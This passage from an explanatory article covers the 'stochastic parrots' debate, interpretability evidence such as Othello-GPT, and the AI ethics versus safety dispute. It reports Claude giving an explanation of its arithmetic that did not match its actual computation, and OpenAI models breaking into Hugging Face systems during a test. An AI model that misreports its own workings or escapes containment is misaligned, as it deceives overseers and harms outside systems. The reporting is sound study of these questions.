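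Text is full of clues to those relations, because people who had the concepts wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill compare learning the relations from text to working out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement. They cite a study in which a model trained only on text learned much of how close different colours are to one another. They accept that the octopus could not pick out a coconut. But someone who has never heard of H2O could not identify water by its chemical composition either, yet still has most of the concept of water.

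Bender and Koller's definition partly avoids this criticism because it ties meaning to what speakers intend, and people can intend to talk about justice. Building meaning entirely out of relations also raises a problem. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that loosening the link between words and the world does not explain how a model's meanings are grounded. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) adds that conceptual role theories traditionally also require sensitivity to inference and to how concepts combine. A model that has only learned which words are similar would not meet that standard.

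A related defence of the models accepts that meaning requires reference but argues that reference is easier to achieve. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without any contact with it, because they belong to a community that uses the name. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Mandelkern and Linzen argued in 2024 that models may inherit reference from the same community through its text. But in the best-known version of this theory, Saul Kripke's, a speaker who picks up a name must intend to use it as others do, so the defence still depends on whether models can have such intentions. In a 2022 poll of NLP researchers that the survey cites, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

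### Looking inside the models

Piantadosi and Hill argued that nobody can tell from a model's training data which meanings the model has acquired, and that researchers have to examine its internal states. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) did this with Othello-GPT, a small language model trained on 20 million games of Othello. In Othello, players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip the opponent's discs by trapping them. The training games consisted of random legal moves. The model received only lists of moves such as "A4", without the rules or any indication that a board existed.

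Li and colleagues trained a language model on Othello games, and it learned to continue a game with a legal move 99.99% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when they left out all the training games that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

They then used probes to test whether the model tracked the board. A probe is a small separate program that takes the model's internal numbers partway through a calculation and predicts from them whether a square is empty, black or white. Linear probes, which can only weight the numbers and add them up, got more than 20% of the squares wrong. More complex probes got as few as 1.7% wrong. On an untrained copy of the model, the complex probes got about 26% wrong, so they were detecting something the model had learned.

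A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Li and colleagues also changed the model's internal numbers until the probe's output showed a different colour for one square. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors after the change, compared with 2.68 without it. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

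Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the board was easier to read than Li's team had thought. The model encodes each disc as "mine" or "yours" depending on whose turn it is, and a linear probe for those categories is up to 99.6% accurate. But they also found that late in the game the model often arrives at the legal moves before it has computed the whole board, so it probably uses shortcuts as well.

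Bender and colleagues wrote that a language model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world" and could not be, given what the training data contains. Othello-GPT is a counterexample to that inference, because it built a model of the board from sequences of symbols. But Othello is about the easiest possible case, because a list of moves determines the position of every disc in a way that no amount of text determines the state of the real world.

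In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for similar structure in the company's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an approximate copy of the model out of "features", components that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They traced how the features influenced one another, then tested the results by altering the original model. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and led to the answer, Austin. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. If it had memorised a sentence about Dallas, the swap should not have produced the capital of California.

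Lindsey and colleagues also had the model complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The line then ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it ended in "habit". Piantadosi and Hill had guessed in 2022 that models probably did some planning like this.

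The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. They found planned rhymes in only about half of the poems. They call their cases existence proofs, which are enough to refute the claim that language models never have such structure but don't show how often models use it. The Texas features also stand in the right relations to Dallas and Austin, as conceptual role theory requires, but Bender and Koller would require communicative intent as well.

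### Training on more than text

Othello-GPT learned from sequences alone, as the octopus did. Developers of current chatbots also train them on images, on people's ratings of their answers, and on mathematics and programming problems whose answers software can check. So the premise that training data contains only form is no longer true of these systems.

Bender and Koller limited their argument to training on form alone, and they accepted that a model might learn meaning from data that also represents what the words are about. In one of their examples, a model is trained on all the Java code on GitHub, but with no compiler and no record of what any program does when it runs. They argued that nobody could expect this model to work out a program's output, because the code does not contain it. Developers now provide the missing information by running programs that a model writes and training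 it to make the kinds that worked more likely.

A sceptic can answer that each of these additions is narrow. A photograph shows what a coconut looks like but not why A wants to launch one, and a rating records that somebody liked an answer but not what they hoped to learn. This is a reasonable point about how much meaning a model can pick up, but it is a weaker claim than the original argument that a model could not pick up any.

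### The mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems in mathematics. About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, according to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. They found that only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, which software can sometimes find just by searching, and that most of the others were general proofs. On 16 October, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, wrote that AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally".

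In 2021 Bender and colleagues described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together" sequences of forms from its training data. That description does not fit this model, because its training data cannot have contained solutions to problems that were then unsolved, and a haphazard sequence of steps would not pass a proof checker.

Someone who agrees with Bender can still deny that the proofs involve meaning. A Lean proof is purely formal, and the program that checks it understands nothing. OpenAI's release contains examples in which the formal code does not match what the paper means. According to a passage from the Xena post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on the social network Mathstodon, 290 of the results came with Lean code, and in about 38 of these the code does not state the paper's main theorem. Lean cannot catch this, because it checks that a proof establishes the formal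 statement in the code, not that this statement matches the one in the paper.

With this defence, the original argument loses most of its practical force. Bender and colleagues wrote that language models succeed only at tasks "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form", which in 2021 sounded like a severe limit. If those tasks include settling open problems in mathematics, the statement is no longer much use for predicting what the models will be unable to do.

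### Description or hypothesis?

In May 2026 Bender replied that "stochastic parrot" is a description and not an empirical hypothesis. If so, new results about what models can do don't refute it. She also conceded that models trained on both images and text may understand in a thin sense.

Her reply is consistent with part of the 2021 paper. Bender and colleagues defined a language model as a system trained to predict strings of text. This training makes no reference to meaning because it measures only how good the predictions are. They also described communication as taking place between people who have intents and keep track of what the other person knows. If meaning requires this, a system that only predicts text lacks it by definition. Piantadosi and Hill reject the definition, but neither probing experiments nor proofs could show it to be false.

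Other sentences in the paper are hypotheses. Bender and colleagues wrote that the lack of understanding "can be shown by careful manipulation of the test data", so experimental evidence against their claim has to count too. They denied that a language model has "any model of the world". That is a claim about what happens inside the software, and the evidence from Othello-GPT and the Texas features contradicts it. The paper's word "haphazardly" is also wrong for a model that chooses a rhyme before it starts the line.

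The claim that "no actual language understanding is taking place" is partly a matter of definition and partly testable. Bender and Koller define understanding as recovering what the speaker intended, which people can test by making an indirect or badly worded request and checking whether the response fits what they meant. Chatbots now usually pass this test, which is evidence of understanding in Bender and Koller's own sense, though it doesn't show that chatbots have intentions of their own.

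Bender's concession about images is consistent with her argument from 2020. But the leading chatbots are all trained on images, so her concession means that the description "without any reference to meaning" no longer fits the systems people most often call stochastic parrots.

### What readers supply

Bender and colleagues also made a claim about readers that does not depend on what happens inside a model. When people read something, they form a picture of the writer, including what the writer believes, wants and assumes the reader already knows. They do this even when the writer is a stranger. They also do it when no person wrote the text, and then they supply the beliefs and purposes they find in it. In the octopus thought experiment, A does this when the octopus praises the catapult.

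"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" gives the example of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested in 2017 after he posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Facebook's automatic translation had turned this into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Bender and colleagues point out that his post differs from text that a model generates from scratch, because the man did mean something. But the police took the software's words for his. The translation was fluent, so they had no reason to check it, whereas a garbled one might have made them suspicious. The case shows that a fluent sentence and a trusting reader are enough to cause harm, and better models make readers more trusting. It is not evidence about whether large models understand anything.

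Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a milder example, from a model with a good deal of internal structure. Claude added 36 and 59 by two parallel routes, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described the school method of carrying the one. This explanation described how people add, though most readers would take it for an account of what the software had just done.

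Bender and colleagues conclude that synthetic text can enter conversations "without any person or entity being accountable for it". If a person says something false, others can ask them to defend it or take it back. In a footnote, the authors suggest using accountability to tell real communicative intent from text that a developer has merely steered towards a topic or style. The test is whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, answers for the truth of what it produces.

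A company can change the answer to that question without changing its model. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* stated that an AI system had generated the arguments and that "we take responsibility for their correctness". In October, OpenAI withdrew three of 722 manuscripts within a day of posting them, after finding a sign error that affected those three, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. But OpenAI's staff had helped to prepare the August papers, while a chatbot's answer normally reaches the user before anyone at the company has read it.

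## The paper's influence and the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety

Bender credits the phrase "stochastic parrot" partly to a September 2020 email about "randomized parrots" from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the best-known members of the AI safety community. Researchers and advocates in that community focus mainly on keeping increasingly capable AI under control and avoiding catastrophe. The paper became a central text for the AI ethics community, which focuses mainly on present harms such as bias, labour exploitation and concentrated corporate power. The two communities have argued, especially since 2023, about which dangers deserve attention, and both have used the paper to make their case.

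### How the phrase spread

The dispute at Google gave the subject of large language models its first large audience. In the week after Gebru announced her dismissal, search traffic for "large language models" went from zero to 100, according to Tech Brew's *Emily M. Bender Talks Large Language Models* (2021). These are presumably Google Trends figures, where 100 is the peak for the period shown, so they indicate a sudden rise but not how many people searched.

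On 4 December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, its chief executive Sam Altman tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". The joke was that people also produce language by prediction. According to Tyson in *LLM?*, Bender thought Altman had totally missed the point. In 2023, New York Magazine's profile of her, *You Are Not a Parrot*, introduced the phrase to general readers. In January 2024 the American Dialect Society voted "stochastic parrot" the AI-related word of 2023.

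Bender told IEEE Spectrum in June 2026 that other people had turned the phrase "stochastic parrots" into an insult and that she had meant only to describe vividly what the software does. But the insult is hard to separate from the word "parrot". Gebru said in October 2026 that it means to repeat without understanding, which is why critics of AI like the phrase and defenders of AI resent it.

Some critics of the industry are now uneasy with the parrot metaphor too. In *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, Ray and Guest (2026) describe a split between those who use it to dismiss language models and those who soften their criticism as the models improve. Ray and Guest think both sides should ask whose work the software replaces and who pays for it. In Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks*, the writer Eryk Salvaggio proposed "stochastic flocks" instead to describe systems in which several software agents work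 together.

### What later research took from it

Around 5,000 academic works had cited the paper by late 2024. One of the earliest influential ones came from DeepMind, which has the same parent company as Google. In December 2021, a year after Google ordered the paper's withdrawal, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, which listed 21 risks in six groups. They cited Bender and her co-authors on the danger that a model locks in the values of one community at one time. Their list also included bias, environmental harm and risks that the earlier paper had not developed, such as job losses from automation.

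Bender and colleagues had asked whether developers could watermark synthetic text to make it detectable. In January 2023 researchers at the University of Maryland published a method for doing this. Before the model picks each word, the software uses the previous word to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, then makes the green words slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone who knows the rule can count the green words. If half the vocabulary is green, 200 words of ordinary text should contain about 100 green words, give or take 7. Ordinary text of that length would contain 140 or more green words less than once in 100 million times.

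Google later built a watermark into its Gemini assistant and reported in *Nature* in 2024 that a test on nearly 20 million responses had found no loss of quality. OpenAI also developed one but held it back, partly because many users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had one. The EU's AI Act now requires providers to mark synthetic text in a form that machines can detect. Watermarks help identify text from companies that cooperate, but paraphrasing weakens them and people who run a model on their own computers can switch them off, so they do little against someone determined to deceive.

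The paper had less success with its other proposal. It called work on synthetic human behaviour a "bright line" in ethical AI development and warned that software which convincingly imitates people could cause extreme harm. Since 2022, the industry's main product has been the chatbot, which converses in the first person. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges chatted by text with a person and a model at the same time, and took GPT-4.5 for the person 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a character. European law requires companies to tell people they are dealing with a machine, but it does not forbid software that imitates people.

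Critics of chatbots still hold this idea. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) calls for more AI systems that do not converse. In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) instead recommend describing software by what people build it to do and attributing actions to the people who use it.

### DAIR and *The AI Con*

Gebru launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) on 2 December 2021, a year after Google dismissed her, with $3.7 million from charitable foundations. Alex Hanna, who had presented the Ethical AI team's demands to Google's chief executive, joined soon afterwards. DAIR does what it calls community-rooted research. An early project used satellite images to study how residential segregation under apartheid still shapes South African townships.

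DAIR also addresses the problem Gebru met at Google, where the company paying for the research could stop it. In an interview with Satyanarayana (*Timnit Gebru*, 2026), she called AI research "corporate-driven and sloppy" and said its funding should not come from corporations or the military. Her example of a better approach was Te Hiku Media, a small New Zealand organisation that builds tools for reviving languages. However, foundation money has its own conditions, and DAIR's budget is too small to train a leading model. It can criticise such models but cannot build one of its own, which Gebru does not want to do anyway.

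Bender and Hanna published *The AI Con* in May 2025. They argue that "artificial intelligence" is a marketing term and that predictions of an AI paradise and an AI apocalypse are two versions of the same sales pitch. Bender developed the first point in an encyclopedia-style article, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The term covers chess programs, protein prediction, face matching and chatbots, so a success in one lends credibility to the others. This is a good reason to ask which technology produced a given result, but a poor reason to doubt the result. A New Scientist review listed on Bender's *Media* page has a headline calling the book "a one-sided attempt to puncture the AI bubble".

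### The pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it. The letter's first sentence said that systems with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks to society. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was the first work cited in support.

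The letter cited the paper as evidence that AI systems with human-competitive intelligence pose risks, but the paper attributes the serious risks it describes to systems that only seem intelligent. Bender objected that claims of human-competitive intelligence were themselves one of the harms.

The four authors replied together on 31 March. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They argued that the letter drew attention to imaginary powerful minds and away from companies that were already exploiting workers, taking other people's data, flooding the world with synthetic media and concentrating power. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose what they build and take responsibility for its effects.

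Their criticism was fair about the letter's emphasis but less so about its content, which also included questions about propaganda and job losses and a call for companies to be liable for harm their systems cause. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that citing someone meant only that the person supported that one sentence, and that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. No laboratory adopted the pause proposed in the letter.

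### The case against existential risk

Gebru's main complaint is that talk of human extinction benefits the companies that sell AI. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said that technology executives were "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" instead of discussing their faults. A warning that a product could destroy the world also advertises its power. Such a warning can shift blame too, from the company that carelessly tested or sold the product to "the model" itself.

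Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres looked for the origin of these ideas in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Followers of the first four hope that technology will transform or replace the human species. Rationalists want to improve human reasoning, effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their money and time, and longtermists give great moral weight to people who will live in the far future. Gebru and Torres trace the bundle back to twentieth-century eugenics, partly through the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" and was president of the British Eugenics Society. They argue that the same beliefs, and often the same donors, are behind both the race to build artificial general intelligence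 (AGI), a system that could do most intellectual work, and the warnings about it.

The donors do overlap. Jaan Tallinn, for example, co-founded one charity concerned with extinction risk, gave money to others and led an early investment round in Anthropic. But the origin of an idea does not show whether it is true. The seven movements also include both people who want to speed up AI and people who want to ban it. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who defend transhumanism from the left, called the critique a conspiracy theory. Fear of extinction does not depend on longtermism, since anyone who cares about people alive today has reason to prevent extinction.

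Gebru and Torres's engineering argument is more convincing. Engineers test a bridge or a drug for a stated purpose under stated conditions. A system meant to do anything for anyone has no such limits, so nobody can test it adequately. They conclude that developers should build systems with a defined task. Many AI safety researchers would agree that such a general system can't be adequately tested, and they worry about AGI for that reason.

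### The case for taking it seriously

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in 2024, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Russell and 22 others argued that companies were racing to build systems that act on their own, without knowing how to make them reliably follow human intentions. They listed social injustice, crime and mass surveillance as dangers alongside an irreversible loss of human control, and asked governments to require safety measures that become stricter as capabilities grow. Bengio has also rejected requests to stop discussing catastrophe and focus on present harms, arguing that society has to deal with both.

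Others in the AI safety community have been less conciliatory. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. Asked by CNN about Gebru and other Google critics, he said their concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as machines becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. Remarks like this help explain the fear that existential risk will distract from other concerns.

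Hinton's departure also weakens the theory that the warnings are marketing, because he no longer had a product to sell. Even a self-interested warning can be correct. A drug company profits from fear of a disease, but the disease may still be dangerous. People have to examine an AI system to find out whether it could escape control.

The companies' conduct gives mixed evidence about their motives. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety plans for the most expensive models. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. Their opposition would be strange if the companies had been spreading fear to obtain regulation, but they could have wanted the prestige of building something dangerous without the legal duties. The voluntary safety standards that AI executives signed at the White House on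 29 September 2026 fit that second explanation well.

Gebru also points out that famous researchers make bad forecasts. Hinton, for instance, predicted that AI would outperform radiologists within five years. This is a reason to distrust anyone's predicted dates, but it does not favour either side, because sceptics have also been wrong. Few of them expected language models to settle open problems in mathematics by 2026. The AI safety community's case rests largely on that trend in capabilities and does not depend on whether the models understand what they write.

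### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS in 2025. They ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total and registered their plans in advance. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They then rated how worried they were about different risks.

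The headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, which was much higher to begin with. If people had a fixed amount of worry, their concern about immediate harms should have fallen. With a sample of this size, Hoes and Gilardi would probably have noticed a large drop.

The result counts against the simplest version of the distraction claim, that people who hear about extinction stop caring about discrimination. But Gebru and Bender are more concerned about legislators, journalists and donors, who have limited time and money to divide between issues. A survey of the public can't show where money or political effort would have gone without the warnings about extinction. Reading a few headlines is also very different from following years of news coverage.

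In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias. This is some evidence for distraction, since one set of risks seems to have displaced another, but the government was also courting AI companies and an American administration hostile to work on bias. In the United States both communities lost ground. Wired reported in March 2025 that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the instructions to its research partners. Neither case shows what happens to funding in general, but the American one suggests that both causes depend on whether a government wants to regulate AI at all.

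### Two communities that rarely work together

In *Mind the Gap!* (2025), Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured the separation between the two fields by mapping co-authorship across 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations were within one field. About 5% of the papers accounted for over 85% of the links between the two, so the connection depends on a small number of people. Researchers in neighbouring fields often have different training and publish in different places, so the separation is not evidence of hostility, but it does mean that few researchers from the two fields have had to settle their disagreements in a joint paper.

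Several researchers have tried to bring the two communities together. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed in 2021 that they cooperate on policies both want, such as audits, without first agreeing on why they want them. Atoosa Kasirzadeh questioned the division itself. Kasirzadeh argues that many smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, could build up until institutions are too weak to survive a shock, so catastrophe need not come from a single superintelligent machine. If this is right, work on present harms also reduces existential risk, although it would do little about a system that escaped control quickly.

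Mitchell, one of the paper's authors, has moved closer to the AI safety community on the question of how much control to give AI systems. She joined Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in 2021. In 2025 she and three colleagues there published *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, which argues that the risks to people grow as developers hand more control to a system.

### Positions in late 2026

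Gebru and Bender have moved the other way. In an interview with the Chinese news outlet The Paper, which Eastmoney (2026) republished, Gebru called the White House agreement a performance and said that companies had got the self-regulation they wanted. She also blamed incompetence, rather than a machine rebellion, for a recent incident in which OpenAI models broke into systems at Hugging Face during a test. In her account, OpenAI's researchers trained the models to exploit security flaws and then failed to isolate them from the internet.

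An AI safety researcher can accept her description of the cause, agree that OpenAI was to blame, and still regard the incident as a warning about control. If a company cannot contain a model that does what it was trained to do, that failure becomes more dangerous as models get better at hacking.

Gebru also doubts the outside evaluators whom companies invite to check their systems. She named METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, and said that its funders and social circle overlap with those of the companies it examines. She would prefer that experienced security specialists do the work. She identifies a real conflict of interest but no error in METR's findings, and evaluators can guard against both by publishing their methods and letting other teams repeat the tests.

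In an interview with Duran (2026), *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)*, Gebru accused OpenAI and Anthropic of using fears about AI as an excuse to delay going public. Fortune reported that Anthropic had in fact filed to go public on 26 October, ten days before the interview appeared. Gebru also rejects "slowing down" as a goal, because it assumes that AI can develop in only one direction and that the only choice is how fast. She would like small organisations around the world to build small models for particular tasks.

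Bender now opposes even careful use of chatbots. Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, call it an "untenable middle ground" to acknowledge the harms and still defend responsible use. They object that such a defence helps the companies, though they do not condemn individual users. They recommend asking what need a tool would meet and whether something else could meet it. They also criticise people who justify AI by pointing to scientific results outside their own field, which they call "wishcasting". This caution is useful for laypeople, but it doesn't answer the mathematicians who have praised AI's results in their own subject.

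This is very different from the 2021 paper, in which Bender and colleagues recommended documenting training data, weighing environmental costs first and consulting the people a system would affect, as ways to build language models responsibly. The change came partly because the industry then grew enormously without adopting most of these recommendations. The AI safety community has criticized the companies about as harshly, but Bender does not regard it as an ally. The notes to *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), an episode of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, her podcast with Hanna, describe leading Democrats as seeking closer ties with the technology industry and with "'AI safety' grifters".

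Bender told IEEE Spectrum in June 2026 that the paper's main omission was the exploitation of labour. It had discussed who appears in the training data and who suffers from the emissions, but not the people whose work makes a model fit for public use. In January 2023 *Time* reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of sexual abuse and violence, so that OpenAI could train its software to filter out such material. When the authors answered the pause letter that March, they put worker exploitation first in their list of harms.
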